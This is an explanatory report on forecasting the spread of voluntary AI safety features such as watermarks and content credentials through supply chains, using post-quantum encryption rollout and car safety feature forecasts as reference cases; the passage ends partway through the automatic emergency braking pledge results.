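# Forecasting How Fast Voluntary AI Safety Features Spread Through Supply Chains

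## What is being forecast, and the basic tools

AI safety features are protections that companies add to AI systems or to the products around them, such as a hidden mark that identifies a picture as AI-generated or a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons. Laws require some of these features, but many are voluntary, meaning that no law requires them when a company adopts them. How fast and how far a voluntary feature spreads depends a good deal on the structure of the industry's supply chain. A few companies, called upstream suppliers, provide the models, cloud services, browsers, cameras and platforms on which thousands of other firms build. When one of these suppliers turns on a feature, it can appear in many downstream products without any action by their makers.

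Forecasting the spread of a voluntary AI safety feature means estimating what share of products, files or uses will have a working version by a given date. Most of these features are too new to have complete adoption histories, so forecasters use the histories of older technologies, such as safety equipment in cars, security standards on the internet and energy-saving modes in computers. They hope these cases form a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to supply a base rate. Any such comparison needs a clear definition of adoption, because the word can mean several different things.

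### The supply chain

A picture in an online advertisement can pass through several companies before a customer sees it. For example, OpenAI trains an image model. Microsoft runs it on Azure, its cloud service, and sells access. A small software firm buys access and builds an app for making adverts. A shop owner types a description into the app, gets a picture and posts it on a social platform, which resizes the file and shows it to the shop's customers.

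The small firm and the shop are invented, but the link between OpenAI and Microsoft is real and already carries a safety feature. According to Microsoft's developer documentation page *Content credentials*, every image generated by OpenAI's models on Azure comes with content credentials, which are signed metadata recording how a media file was made, in an open standard called C2PA. The metadata identifies the image as AI-generated and lists the software and the time, and a signature that traces back to Azure makes tampering evident. Features like this are default-on, meaning they are active unless someone switches them off, so the app's builder has nothing to set up and one decision by the host covers every app that gets its images this way. The shop's customers may not be able to inspect the record, because the app and the platform both handle the file afterwards and either can drop the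 metadata.

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) models this arrangement as a directed graph G = (V, E). Each node in V is a component, and an edge in E runs from component A to component B when somebody used A to make B. A is then a parent of B, and everything upstream of B is its ancestor. In one example, a healthcare app transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One organisation trains a general language model, the app's developer fine-tunes it (trains it further for the narrower job), and two hospitals supply the data. The paper limits nodes to models and datasets, so adding a cloud host or a social platform extends its definition slightly. With that extension, the potential reach of a default is the set of descendants of the node where a supplier sets it.

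For some nodes that set is enormous. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey by the venture-capital firm a16z, found that OpenAI received about 56% of the surveyed enterprises' spending on models. The survey doesn't cover the whole market, but other layers look similar. *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* (Belson, 2025) uses data from Cloudflare, which relays traffic for millions of websites and also rents out AI models. Ten models accounted for 89% of customer accounts on its AI service, and two-thirds of the web requests reaching its network came from Google's Chrome browser.

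A supplier's reach only indicates how far a feature could spread, and Hopkins and colleagues give reasons to doubt that what a supplier adds will arrive intact. AI components blend when developers combine them, so it is hard to tell which earlier component gave a fine-tuned model a particular property. Developers usually know which components they built on directly, but they seldom know the whole supply chain.

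They also tested what happens to information on the way down. In their set-up each firm in a chain explains its own model with a linear approximation, and the last firm, with no access to the models upstream, multiplies the explanations together. They proved a bound on the expected squared error of the result:

error at the end ≤ C₃^(d−1) × (error at the top) + C₄ × (1 + C₃ + … + C₃^(d−2))

Here d is the depth of the chain, and C₃ and C₄ are constants that depend on how noisy and how sensitive the models are. When C₃ is above 1, the bound grows exponentially with depth. In simulations with small neural networks, the chained explanation differed more from the one computed with full access as the chain got longer and as each model drew on more parents. These were toy networks, and the simulations tested explanations rather than safety features, but a provenance record or safety instruction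 that passes from firm to firm faces a similar risk of distortion.

Their other experiment concerns properties built into the model itself. They trained more than 10,000 image classifiers in pairs. Each pair had an upstream model, trained under a fairness constraint whose strength varied, and a downstream model that reused everything except the final layer. Their mathematical analysis shows that the downstream developer can undo the upstream constraint, but with some loss. In the experiment, a stronger upstream constraint worsened the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness that the downstream developer could reach. Upstream choices therefore affect downstream products without fully determining them, so a forecaster can assume neither that downstream products inherit everything nor that they inherit nothing.

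### Five things that people call adoption

"The company has adopted watermarking" could refer to a pledge, an available feature, a feature that is on by default, one that reaches the user intact, or one that works as intended. OpenAI describes all five for its own products in a help page it updated in late November 2026.

It and several other large AI providers have signed a pledge, the EU's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content. Nobody can tell from the signature alone which outputs carry a mark today.

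The company offers a text watermark as an available feature to customers who reach its models through the API, the interface for software developers. The watermark nudges the model's word choices into a pattern that a matching detector can find. Coverage for each customer is zero until that customer turns the watermark on in the settings.

Marking is default-on for images. Pictures from ChatGPT and OpenAI's API carry both content credentials and SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind. The marks can still depend on how the user reaches the model. OpenAI exempts API models that it is about to retire, including gpt-image-1, while Microsoft, in documentation for an older version of its developer portal, promises credentials on all images from the same series. One product can also be at two levels at once. Microsoft says that Microsoft 365 users choose whether an AI-made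 image gets a visible watermark, but the software adds metadata either way.

The first losses occur when signals don't survive copying or editing. A screenshot or file conversion can remove content credentials, and heavy cropping or compression can defeat the watermark. OpenAI combines the two signals because the watermark may outlast an edit that removes the credentials.

The intended effect is the hardest of the five to measure. OpenAI tested its text watermark in the EU's 24 official languages, with the detector set to flag 1% of unmarked text by mistake. The detector caught 69.0% of marked passages in Spanish and 42.2% in Romanian, before OpenAI strengthened the signal in the weaker languages. Only approved research and academic bodies and similar institutions can get the text detector, so ordinary readers cannot check text themselves. Anyone can check an image, but a positive result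 shows only that an OpenAI tool processed the file, not how much of the picture the tool made or whether the caption is accurate. A mark that nobody looks for does very little to stop people being fooled, however many files contain it.

A forecast has to specify which level of adoption it predicts. Pledges and product announcements are the easiest to count, which is probably why so many headline figures are based on them.

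### Coverage as a sum over suppliers

Coverage is the share of all relevant products, files or uses in which the feature is present and working. With several suppliers it is a weighted sum:

C(t) = Σᵢ mᵢ(t) × aᵢ(t) × rᵢ(t)

In this formula, mᵢ is supplier i's share of the market at time t, and aᵢ is the share of that supplier's output with the feature on. The last term, rᵢ, is pass-through, the share of cases in which a feature added upstream still works when it reaches the end user. Suppose three suppliers divide a market, two of them adopt the feature fully, and 60% of marks still work when they reach the end user.

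| Supplier | Market share | Output with feature on | Pass-through | Contribution to coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 100% | 60% | 30% |
| B | 30% | 100% | 60% | 18% |
| C | 20% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | | 48% |

A news story could truthfully report that suppliers with 80% of the market have adopted the feature, even though fewer than half of the files people see have a working mark. Bringing in supplier C would add 12 percentage points to coverage, while raising pass-through from 60% to 90% without C would add 24. If pass-through never improves, coverage cannot exceed 60% even if all three suppliers adopt.

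When a file changes hands several times, its overall pass-through is the product of the rates at each hand-over. Four hand-overs that each preserve 88% of marks leave about 60% at the end, so the total can be poor even when every company looks fairly careful. This calculation assumes that losses are independent, which they may not be. If a platform strips metadata from every upload, metadata pass-through is zero for files that go through it, whatever the other companies do. Measuring rᵢ end to end for each supplier is safer than multiplying averages.

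Market share is also a problem because it must be in the same unit as the coverage, and published figures usually count something else. If the question is what share of images carry a mark, mᵢ has to be a share of images. The panel data that a16z cites put OpenAI in about 85% of companies and Anthropic in about 55%, which adds up to 140% because many companies use both. Those numbers are good measures of popularity, but they cannot go into the formula. The 56% share of spending could be used for a question about spending.

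### Two smooth curves

The formula gives coverage at one moment. For its path over time, forecasters usually reach for an S-curve, which is slow at first, then fast, then slow again as it nears a ceiling. The ceiling is the highest coverage that adoption approaches if incentives do not change. The simplest version is the logistic curve:

C(t) = K / (1 + e^(−g(t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling, g sets the speed, and t₀ is the date at which coverage, C, reaches half of K. Growth at any moment equals g × C × (1 − C/K), so it depends on both current coverage and how much room is left below the ceiling. Coverage takes about 4.4/g years to rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. With K at 60% and g at 1 per year, it rises from 6% to 54% in about 4.4 years.

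Early data on a new technology can't determine the ceiling K of a logistic curve. While C is far below K, the curve is almost exactly K × e^(−g·t₀) × e^(g·t), an ordinary exponential. Forecasters can estimate g and the combined quantity K × e^(−g·t₀) from the data, but they can't separate K from t₀. For years, a feature on its way to 30% coverage can look identical to one on its way to 90%. Forecasters therefore have to estimate the ceiling from other evidence, such as the supplier-by-supplier sum or the record of similar cases.

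Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, published the other standard model in 1969 to forecast sales of household durables. It splits the reasons for adopting into two. If F is the fraction of eventual adopters who have already adopted, then:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The innovation parameter, p, is the rate at which people adopt on their own account or because of outside influence such as advertising. The imitation parameter, q, multiplies F, so its pull strengthens as more people adopt. The factor (1 − F) is the fraction still to be won over. Starting from zero, the solution is:

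F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) × e^(−(p+q)t))

Coverage is then K × F(t). If q is zero, the curve rises fastest on the first day and then flattens. Setting p to zero gives the logistic curve, which rises only if there are already some adopters at the start. Across many past products, p has averaged about 0.03 and q about 0.38, with time measured in years. At those values, 3.6% of eventual adopters have adopted after one year, half after six and a half years, and 90% after nearly twelve.

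### Why a few large decisions make steps

Both curves work when thousands of buyers decide more or less separately, because the accidents of individual decisions cancel out. With only a handful of suppliers, they do not. Suppose each supplier has probability a of having adopted by some date, independently of the others. Leaving pass-through aside, expected coverage is a, and its variance is a(1 − a) × Σ mᵢ², where mᵢ is supplier i's market share. If a = 50%, the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points for a thousand equal suppliers, but 31 points for three suppliers with 50, 30 and 20% of the market. Expected coverage is 50% in both cases, but it is close to useless as a prediction in the concentrated market. If suppliers also copy one another, the spread is wider still.

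The recent change in web encryption is a large-scale example of this. Future quantum computers could break the methods browsers and websites have long used to agree on a secret key, so engineers designed "post-quantum" replacements. A connection is protected only if both ends support the new method. A timeline in Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) shows that a few decisions produced most of the adoption. Cloudflare turned the new method on for nearly all the websites it serves in October 2022. Chrome made it the default on desktop computers in March 2024. Chrome on Android and Firefox on desktop followed in November 2024, and Apple's new operating systems in the autumn of 2025. By late October 2025, the method protected more than half of human traffic to Cloudflare.

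Apple's step is the clearest. Belson found that just under 2% of requests from iPhones and other iOS devices had post-quantum support before the release of iOS 26. Four days after it, the figure was 11%, and by early December it was above 25%. No wave of imitation among iPhone owners could produce that. Yet the step was not vertical either, presumably because people take time to install an update. A more realistic model keeps the supplier sum and gives each supplier a decision date Tᵢ:

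C(t) = Σᵢ mᵢ × rᵢ × Uᵢ(t − Tᵢ)

Uᵢ is zero before the decision, then rises as users update or replace what they have, and may well follow a small S-curve of its own. Most of the uncertainty is in the decision dates, which depend on a few companies' engineering problems and commercial plans. Past coverage contains little information about either. Google first tried post-quantum encryption in Chrome in 2016, but some network equipment could not handle the larger messages. Cloudflare estimates that without such faults the rollout would have come about five years earlier. In 2023, there was still almost no coverage data to fit a curve to.

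Someone who knew the pending decisions could do better. *The state of the post-quantum Internet* (Westerbaan, March 2024) reported that nearly 2% of connections to Cloudflare over the current encryption protocol were post-quantum, and predicted a double-digit share by the end of the year. A Bass curve with average parameters, starting from 2%, would have reached between 5 and 6% by then. The actual share at the start of 2025 was 29% of human traffic. The 2% and 29% figures have slightly different bases, and average parameters for household durables are easy to beat, but it is still informative that the curve was too low. Westerbaan's insider forecast was correct, but its double-digit threshold was also well below the outcome.

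The same migration also depends on the origin servers behind Cloudflare's network, which its customers run themselves. Only 0.5% of these servers supported the new method in 2023, and 3.7% did by October 2025, when more than half of human traffic on the browser side already had it. Cloudflare's explanation is that many more people have to act before the number rises. Even 3.7% overstates use, because Cloudflare's scans measure support, and a server that supports the method may still prefer an older one. In September 2026, Cloudflare's *Automatic Key Exchange* announced that the company's network would choose post-quantum connections to origin servers automatically. Cloudflare reasoned that the job could not depend on millions of site operators becoming experts in cryptography. At least for servers that already had the software, adoption then depended on one large supplier instead of many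 site operators.

Curve-fitting is a rough substitute for the sum of steps. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (Alpay and Alpay, 2025) presents a sum of two logistic curves, each with its own ceiling, timing and speed. This model can describe two waves of adoption neatly once both have happened, but it cannot be used to predict when a future wave will begin.

### Push and pull

In the browser case the feature spread by push, meaning that suppliers changed a default and everyone downstream received it. A feature spreads by pull when buyers, or the authorities over them, require it and suppliers respond. Governments also exert pull on post-quantum encryption. Cloudflare lists their target dates for completing the change, from 2030 in Australia to 2035 in the United Kingdom, with the European Union using both years for different applications. Browser defaults covered most human traffic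 years before the earliest of these dates. Push was not the only cause, however, because the suppliers were adopting algorithms from a public competition that the US standards agency NIST had run since 2016.

Push and pull enter the sum differently. A supplier's default can take aᵢ from zero to nearly one for all its customers at once. A buyer's requirement at first affects only what that buyer purchases, so its direct contribution is limited by the buyer's share of the market. The requirement has a much larger effect if the supplier decides that maintaining two versions is not worth the trouble and changes the product for everyone.

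Law can act as pull before it binds anyone, because companies sometimes adopt a feature when they expect it to be required, a pattern known as anticipatory compliance. Adobe's *C2PA metadata in AI Assistant* describes a small example. Adobe automatically attaches content credentials to images that customers generate or edit with the assistant in Journey Optimizer, its marketing software, and cites new and emerging transparency laws as the reason. OpenAI watermarks ChatGPT's text by default only in the EU, where it says the AI Act requires a mark, while its image marks have no such regional limit. Text watermarking in the EU is therefore poor evidence of what companies do voluntarily, and a forecaster who counted it as voluntary adoption would overestimate how far the feature will spread where no law applies.

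### Flow and stock

Coverage of what is new can be far from coverage of what exists. Flow is what people newly make in a period; stock is everything in use, old and new. If new items make up a fraction n of the stock at the end of each year, and the items that drop out are typical of the old stock, then:

S(this year) = (1 − n) × S(last year) + n × C(this year)

S is coverage of the stock and C is coverage of the flow. If C stays at the 48% from the toy market and a fifth of the stock is new each year, S is 9.6% after one year and 32% after five. Car safety forecasters use a more careful version of this reasoning, because cars stay on the road long after their makers have improved the next model.

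Suppliers can update some stocks after release but not others. Apple's update reached phones that people had bought years earlier, so the stock of devices changed within days. OpenAI warns that content made before its marks existed will show no signal, and making marks the default later will not add them to pictures already in circulation. Similarly, a browser update cannot protect a connection that an eavesdropper recorded in 2020 under the old encryption method.

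## Car safety features: forecasts of how long the whole fleet takes

Safety features spread slowly through the fleet, meaning all the vehicles registered for use on the road, because cars stay in use for so long. The average passenger vehicle in the United States is 12.8 years old, according to the National Safety Council, a nonprofit, and that figure has risen by about 10% in ten years. Even if every carmaker adopted a feature on the same day, it would take a couple of decades to reach nearly the whole fleet.

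The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a research group that American car insurers fund, forecasts how safety features spread through the whole fleet. Its sister organisation, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), tests and rates cars. HLDI published its first forecast, *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles*, in 2012 and has updated it almost every year. The method has stayed much the same, so anyone can score the early forecasts against the later editions.

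### How HLDI makes a forecast

HLDI records whether a feature is standard, optional or not available for every combination of model year, make and series (roughly what a buyer would call a model). It then matches these records to registration counts, which show how many vehicles of each model year were on the road in each calendar year. The 2012 forecasts used counts for 1976 to 2010.

The counts matter because new features tend to appear first on luxury cars, which sell in small numbers. Forward collision warning, which alerts drivers who are about to hit the vehicle in front, was standard or optional on 12% of new series in the 2010 model year, but on 1.1% of all registered vehicles. Part of that gap is due to older cars in the fleet, but HLDI warns that a count of series can mislead even for new cars.

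HLDI then projects the fleet year by year to 2050, for which it needs to estimate how many new vehicles will enter the fleet and how many old ones will leave. In 2012, it assumed 10 million new vehicles every year, rounded from an average of 9,869,344 over the previous five years. That average included 2009, a recession year with only 6.9 million new vehicles.

HLDI estimated how many vehicles would disappear using attrition rates, the average share of vehicles that had left the register as they reached each age. For example, the number of vehicles turning three had fallen by 1.46%. The register held 13,572,642 vehicles of the 2008 model year in 2010, so HLDI projected 13,374,396 for 2011.

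Let N(t, a) be the number of vehicles of age a in year t, d(a) the attrition rate on reaching age a, and f(t, a) the share of those vehicles with the feature. The fleet-turnover model is then:

N(t + 1, a + 1) = N(t, a) × (1 − d(a + 1))

S(t) = Σₐ N(t, a) × f(t, a) / Σₐ N(t, a)

S is coverage of the fleet. For past years, f comes straight from the feature list. For future years HLDI estimates it with a regression that has only two inputs:

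f = Φ(b₀ + b₁ × calendar year + b₂ × model year)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. It turns −1.28 into 10%, 0 into 50% and 1.64 into 95%. HLDI calls this a logistic regression with a probit link, but it is usually called probit regression. If b₂ is 0.25 and the calendar year makes no difference, the share of new cars with the feature rises from 10% to 95% in just under 12 model years. The resulting S-curve is very like the logistic one, except that HLDI has fixed the ceiling at 100%.

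The regression doesn't include prices, carmakers' plans or the law. HLDI adds legal requirements by hand. In 2012, it did this for driver front airbags and electronic stability control (a system that brakes individual wheels to stop a skid), setting the share to 100% for model years after a federal rule took effect.

Keeping track of cars' ages makes a large difference to the forecast. The news article *New safety tech takes decades to hit entire car market* (2012) divides 240 million registered vehicles by about 10 million new cars a year, which gives at least 24 years to replace them all. If owners scrapped one car in 24 each year at random, many old cars would survive by chance, and a feature on every new car would take about 70 years to reach 95% of the fleet, compared with about 23 years if owners always scrapped the oldest cars first. HLDI's own results for such a feature are close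 to 23 years, so real owners apparently behave much more like the oldest-first case. The simple stock formula, which assumes that the cars scrapped are typical of the fleet, would therefore greatly overestimate the time.

HLDI later relaxed its assumption that nothing about the fleet would change. In the 2024 edition, it assumes that new registrations grow by 0.7% a year and attrition slows by 0.19% with each model year, both in line with 30-year trends.

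### Available, equipped and switched on

The 2012 forecasts are about availability. HLDI counts a feature as available on a vehicle if it was standard or optional for that series, whether or not the buyer paid for it. In 2007, for example, 7.1% of registered vehicles had stability control as standard and another 9.2% belonged to series that offered it as an option, so HLDI counted it as available on 16.3%. The share that had it could have been anywhere between 7.1% and 16.3%.

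HLDI has since started to estimate the share of vehicles equipped with a feature, and the 2017 edition added the word "fitment" to the title. HLDI uses vehicle identification numbers from a limited set of manufacturers, 13 by 2024, to calculate how often buyers chose an option. It then applies those rates to other manufacturers' vehicles of similar model year, size, class and base price. Where it has too little information, it uses only the year and the price. Leaving out one manufacturer at a time barely changed most of the results, but a few manufacturers made a larger difference.

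The share of vehicles on which a feature is available can be much higher than the share that have it. In 2023, automatic emergency braking (AEB), which applies the brakes if the driver doesn't react in time, was available on 36.3% of registered vehicles, while HLDI estimated that 27.5% had it. Those figures imply that about 76% of the vehicles on which AEB was available had it. For rear cameras, the share was about 63%. Adaptive cruise control with lane centering was available on 12% of registered vehicles, but only 5% had it. When only equipped vehicles are counted, a feature reaches half the fleet one to five years later.

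Drivers can also switch some features off. *Advanced driver assistance*, an IIHS overview by Mueller, reports that AEB was on in 93% of more than 2,000 vehicles observed arriving at dealerships in 2023. If the same was true of the whole fleet, about 26% of vehicles had AEB fitted and switched on that year, compared with 36% based on the availability figure.

Drivers have been less accepting of lane departure systems. *ADAS and Automated Driving* (Moore, 2025), a presentation by HLDI's head of insurance operations, reports that an average of 51% were switched on in a 2018 study and 87% in a 2024 study. Mueller mentions that drivers were more likely to leave the system on if it vibrated than if it beeped, which suggests that a default only lasts if people can tolerate it.

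### The 2012 forecasts

HLDI's first bulletin covered six features at very different stages.

| Feature | Available in 2010 | Forecast year for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Antilock brakes | 88% | 2015 |
| Driver front airbags | 88% | 2016 |
| Driver side airbags | 49% | 2026 |
| Head-protecting side airbags | 41% | 2028 |
| Electronic stability control | 27% | 2029 |
| Forward collision warning | 1% | 2049 |

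These are single dates with no ranges. For features that were already on most vehicles, the forecast was mainly a calculation of how quickly old cars would leave the road. But for collision warning, HLDI had to extend a curve almost 40 years from a base of 1%. The bulletin is slightly inconsistent about that date, giving 2049 in the chart and 2050 in the discussion.

HLDI also calculated that if every new vehicle had collision warning from the 2013 model year, availability would reach 95% in 2034, 15 years earlier than on trend. About 22 years of the wait are therefore due to fleet turnover, which no rule about new cars can shorten. The other 15 are due to carmakers adding the feature gradually, and a mandate could remove at most those 15 years.

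The 2034 date was also a best case, because the bulletin came out in April 2012 and carmakers would have had about a year to change every design. Real rules allow much longer. The US government published its rear-camera rule in 2014, and the rule took full effect in May 2018. With four years' notice, a collision-warning rule made in 2012 would have moved the 95% date to about 2038, saving roughly 11 years.

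### How the forecasts have held up

The stability control forecast was too optimistic. HLDI moved the date by which 95% of the fleet would have the feature from 2029 to 2035 in its 2022 edition, then to 2034 in its 2024 edition. Mueller, citing a 2026 HLDI study, says only that this will happen in the 2030s at the earliest.

This miss is informative because HLDI already knew that new cars would have stability control. Federal law has required it on all light-duty vehicles since September 2011, except for some very large pickups that were exempt for a few more years, and HLDI's 2012 forecasting model included that requirement. The error must therefore come mostly from fleet turnover or from the data. HLDI assumed that cars would keep leaving the fleet at their old rate, but they have been lasting longer, which may explain part of the error. However, HLDI tested small changes in attrition and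 found that they made little difference. It also now counts 40 model years instead of 37, which brings in more old cars, and uses revised registration figures from 2009 onwards. It isn't clear from the bulletins how much each of these contributed.

The 2029 forecast could still prove right. Stability control was available on 75% of vehicles in 2021 and 80% in 2023, and a straight line through those points reaches 95% in 2029. But growth has slowed from more than four points a year in the 2010s to two and a half, and it should keep slowing as the remaining cars without the feature are increasingly those whose owners keep them longest. It is probably fair to score the forecast as five years off, though that figure comes from comparing it with another forecast.

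The forecast for collision warning moved earlier. By 2023, what HLDI now calls front crash prevention was available on 44% of registered vehicles, and about 32% had it. HLDI expects 95% of vehicles to have it by 2044, five years earlier than the 2012 forecast. The newer forecast also uses a stricter measure, since it counts only vehicles that have the feature, not all those on which it was available. Some of the apparent speed could come from a wider definition, because the 2012 forecast covered forward collision warning, while the later one covers systems that warn, brake automatically or do both.

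IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) recounts that twenty carmakers pledged in 2016 to make automatic emergency braking (AEB) standard. No regression on data up to 2010 could have anticipated that pledge. HLDI added it to its later forecasts by hand, as it does with laws, and says that predicting which manufacturers will move faster is beyond the scope of its analysis. The regression therefore cannot foresee the sudden jump in adoption that a few large suppliers can produce.

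These revisions also shrink the estimated benefit of a mandate. The trend date has come forward to 2044. The universal-fitting date of 2034 relied on the same turnover assumptions as the stability control forecast. If it was also about five years too early, it should have been 2039, which cuts the gap from 15 years to about five. This correction is rough and mixes two definitions of the feature, but a smaller gap makes sense because a law saves less time when carmakers act faster by themselves.

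HLDI's shorter-term forecasts have done better. In 2022, it predicted that the share of vehicles with AEB would rise from 18% in 2021 to 43% in 2026. A straight line between those values gives 28% for 2023 and 33% for 2024. HLDI estimated the actual share in 2023 at 27.5%, and in June 2025 Moore used a rate of 32.4%, apparently for 2024.

The newer forecasts suggest that the 43% forecast for 2026 was slightly high. The 2024 edition predicts 51% for 2028, and HLDI's May 2025 update, summarised by the National Safety Council, predicts 55% for 2029. Straight lines from the latest estimates to either prediction give 41% or 42% for 2026. A forecast that missed by only one or two points on a predicted rise of 25 points would be very accurate. The 2026 figure should be available in 2027, since HLDI's spring bulletins use registrations up to the end of the previous year.

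IIHS's *Automakers accelerate push to make vehicles safer* gave older HLDI forecasts for 2023, which can now be compared with later estimates. HLDI forecast that AEB would rise from about 5% of the fleet in 2018 to 24% in 2023, and the later estimate was 28%. For curve-adaptive headlights, which swivel as the driver steers into a bend, it forecast 10%, and the later estimate was 7%.

| Forecast | Starting year | Predicted | Later evidence |
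|---|---|---|---|
| Stability control available on 95% of vehicles | 2010 | 2029 | 2034 (newer forecast) |
| Collision warning available on 95% of vehicles | 2010 | 2049 | 2044 (newer forecast, equipped, wider definition) |
| Vehicles with AEB in 2023 | 2018 | 24% | 28% |
| Vehicles with curve-adaptive headlights in 2023 | 2018 | 10% | 7% |
| Vehicles with AEB in 2026 | 2021 | 43% | 41–42% (interpolated) |
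| Vehicles with rear cameras in 2026 | 2021 | 71% | about 69% (interpolated) |

Unsurprisingly, the five-year forecasts are closer. By the simple 24-year calculation, about four-fifths of the cars on the road in 2026 were already there in 2021, and HLDI knew fairly well which features they had. The carmakers' pledge had also largely settled which features new cars would have. A five-year forecast for something that suppliers replace quickly, such as AI models, could not rely on most of what is in use staying the same.

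Even HLDI's figures for past years change slightly between editions. In 2022, HLDI reported that curve-adaptive headlights had been standard on 17% of series in the 2015 model year. Two years later, it gave 15% for the same year. If a forecaster scores predictions to the nearest percentage point, the scores may partly reflect such revisions.

### Spread with and without a mandate

Antilock brakes and driver front airbags look like a natural experiment on the effect of a mandate. Both became continuously available in the mid-1980s. Federal law began requiring the airbags on some vehicles in 1996 and phased in the rest, but never required antilock brakes, because early research did not show that they made cars safer. Yet in 2010 each was available on 88% of registered vehicles.

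The airbag mandate may still have had an effect. Availability overstates how many vehicles had antilock brakes, because buyers could decline the option, whereas every new car sold under the airbag rule had airbags. The share of vehicles that actually had antilock brakes in 2010 was probably lower than 88%. The stability control rule may also explain some of the spread of antilock brakes. Stability control is an extension of antilock braking, so carmakers preparing for that rule had a reason to fit antilock brakes as well. Antilock brakes were standard on 99% of new series by the 2010 model year, about a year before the stability control rule applied to every light vehicle.

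Still, a feature can reach most of the fleet without a mandate, and mandated features don't always spread faster. Antilock brakes were available on 88% of vehicles 25 years after their continuous introduction, while stability control was available on 75% after 26 years, despite its mandate. According to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, stability control took 16 years to become available on a quarter of registered vehicles, and side airbags, which no federal rule required, took ten. The stability control rule came late and could add little among new cars, because carmakers already offered the feature on 95% of new series by the 2010 model year.

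Comparing different features can't isolate the effect of a law, because regulators choose which features to require, partly on evidence of benefit, and when to require them. HLDI's two scenarios for collision warning are a better guide because they hold the feature constant, although both are outputs of a model.

Rear cameras show more clearly what a mandate changes. Carmakers introduced them in the 2002 model year. By 2011, they were standard on 10% of new series and optional on another 53%. The federal rule took full effect in May 2018, and by the 2021 model year cameras were standard on 99%. Many buyers who would once have had to choose and pay for a camera now got one automatically. The availability measure leaves out much of this change because it already counted optional cameras.

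Rear cameras are spreading slowly through the fleet. HLDI estimated that 49% of registered vehicles had one in 2021 and 57% in 2023, and it expects 95% in 2040, which is 22 years after the mandate and 38 after the first cameras. Its other recent forecasts are similar, with stability control reaching 95% about 23 years after the rule and AEB about 22 years after the main deadline in the carmakers' pledge. In 2012, HLDI had forecast only about 18 years for stability control. One model produced all the newer figures, so their agreement is not independent evidence, but they give a usable rule of thumb that the fleet reaches 95% a little over two decades after nearly every new car has the feature. That interval is the same whether a law or a pledge put the feature in new cars.

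### Headlights and the 100% ceiling

Curve-adaptive headlights are the exception in HLDI's data. Carmakers introduced them in the 2004 model year, and by 2013 they were standard on 13% of new vehicle series. The share peaked in 2015 at 17%, or 15% on the revised figures, then fell until 2020 and has recovered slightly since. In the 2023 model year, the headlights were standard on 15% of series and optional on another 20%, while about 7% of registered vehicles had them.

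HLDI's likely explanation for the stall is that carmakers found another way to light the road well. IIHS rates how well headlights light the road, and its tests showed that headlights can earn a good rating without swiveling. The 2022 Honda Insight and Genesis G90 both earned the top rating with LED headlights that don't adapt to curves. Curve-adaptive headlights stalled even though they are useful, since they lower insurance claims, according to IIHS.

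A model with a fixed ceiling of 100% is poorly suited to features that may level off at a lower share. As long as the estimated trend across years is upward, the curve must eventually pass 95%, and a weak trend only delays the date. So HLDI's forecast for the headlights is "sometime after 2050". Its discussion questions whether they will ever become that common, but the regression cannot account for that possibility.

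The headlights were standard or optional on 35% of new series in both 2021 and 2023. If that share stays flat and those series sell as well as the others, availability in the fleet will level off at about 35%. Fewer vehicles will have the headlights, because many buyers decline the option. The May 2025 update predicts that 16% of vehicles will have them in 2029, which is consistent with a ceiling of either 35% or 100%.

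Assuming a ceiling of 100% is safer when the law requires a feature on every new car, though even then it is only approximate. No feature in HLDI's series had reached 100% of registered vehicles, and some may never do so because people keep old cars as collectables. HLDI has been inconsistent about how far to trust the curve. In 2012, it wrote that there was "reason to believe that it does not adequately describe the future data". In the 2022 and 2024 editions, it wrote in a nearly identical sentence that there is no reason to believe this. One version is presumably a mistake, but the headlights example gives reasonable support to the 2012 wording.

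## Automatic emergency braking: a voluntary pledge with a deadline

The pledge that HLDI had to add to its forecasts by hand began in September 2015, when IIHS and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked carmakers to make AEB standard without waiting for a law. NHTSA is the federal agency that writes US vehicle safety standards. Ten companies agreed that month. After a winter of meetings about the details, IIHS (2016) announced in March that 20 carmakers had signed, representing more than 99% of the US market.

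### The terms

Each company promised to fit AEB to at least 95% of the new light vehicles it made for the United States by the production year running from September 2022 to August 2023. Light vehicles were those with a gross weight rating (the most a vehicle may weigh when loaded) of 8,500 pounds or less. Companies had two more years for vehicles with manual gearboxes and three more for vehicles rated above 8,500 and up to 10,000 pounds.

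The performance standard was undemanding. A system had to warn the driver in time to meet two of NHTSA's three criteria, and then brake. IIHS tested the braking on a track at 12 and 25 mph. A system qualified if it cut the car's speed by at least 10 mph in one of these tests, or by at least 5 mph in both, so a car that approached the target at 25 mph and hit it at 15 would pass. Systems did not have to detect pedestrians.

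Companies vouched for their own systems. Each year they reported in a public docket what share of their vehicles had AEB, and IIHS and NHTSA published the results for each company. Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, helped with the monitoring and kept its own count of the models that had AEB as standard. The pledge had no interim milestones, and a company could stop reporting once it reached 95%.

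### The yearly results

In the 2017 production year, fewer than a third of the signatories' vehicles had AEB. About half did a year later, according to NHTSA's *10 automakers equipped most of their 2018 vehicles with automatic emergency braking*. IIHS's *Four automakers meet automatic emergency braking commitments ahead of 2022 target* (2019) reported that four companies had AEB on at least 95% of their vehicles. IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020) put the number at ten, with five companies still equipping fewer than half of their vehicles. Twelve companies had met the target in 2021 and 15 in 2022. All 20 had met it by the 2023 deadline, according to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023).

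Some of the automakers that were slowest to adopt AEB later made large gains. The table shows the percentage of light vehicles with qualifying AEB in each production year, which ends in August.

| Company | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai | 9 | 18 | 78 | 96 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Ford | 2 | 6 | 65 | 91 | 96 | 98 | 98 |
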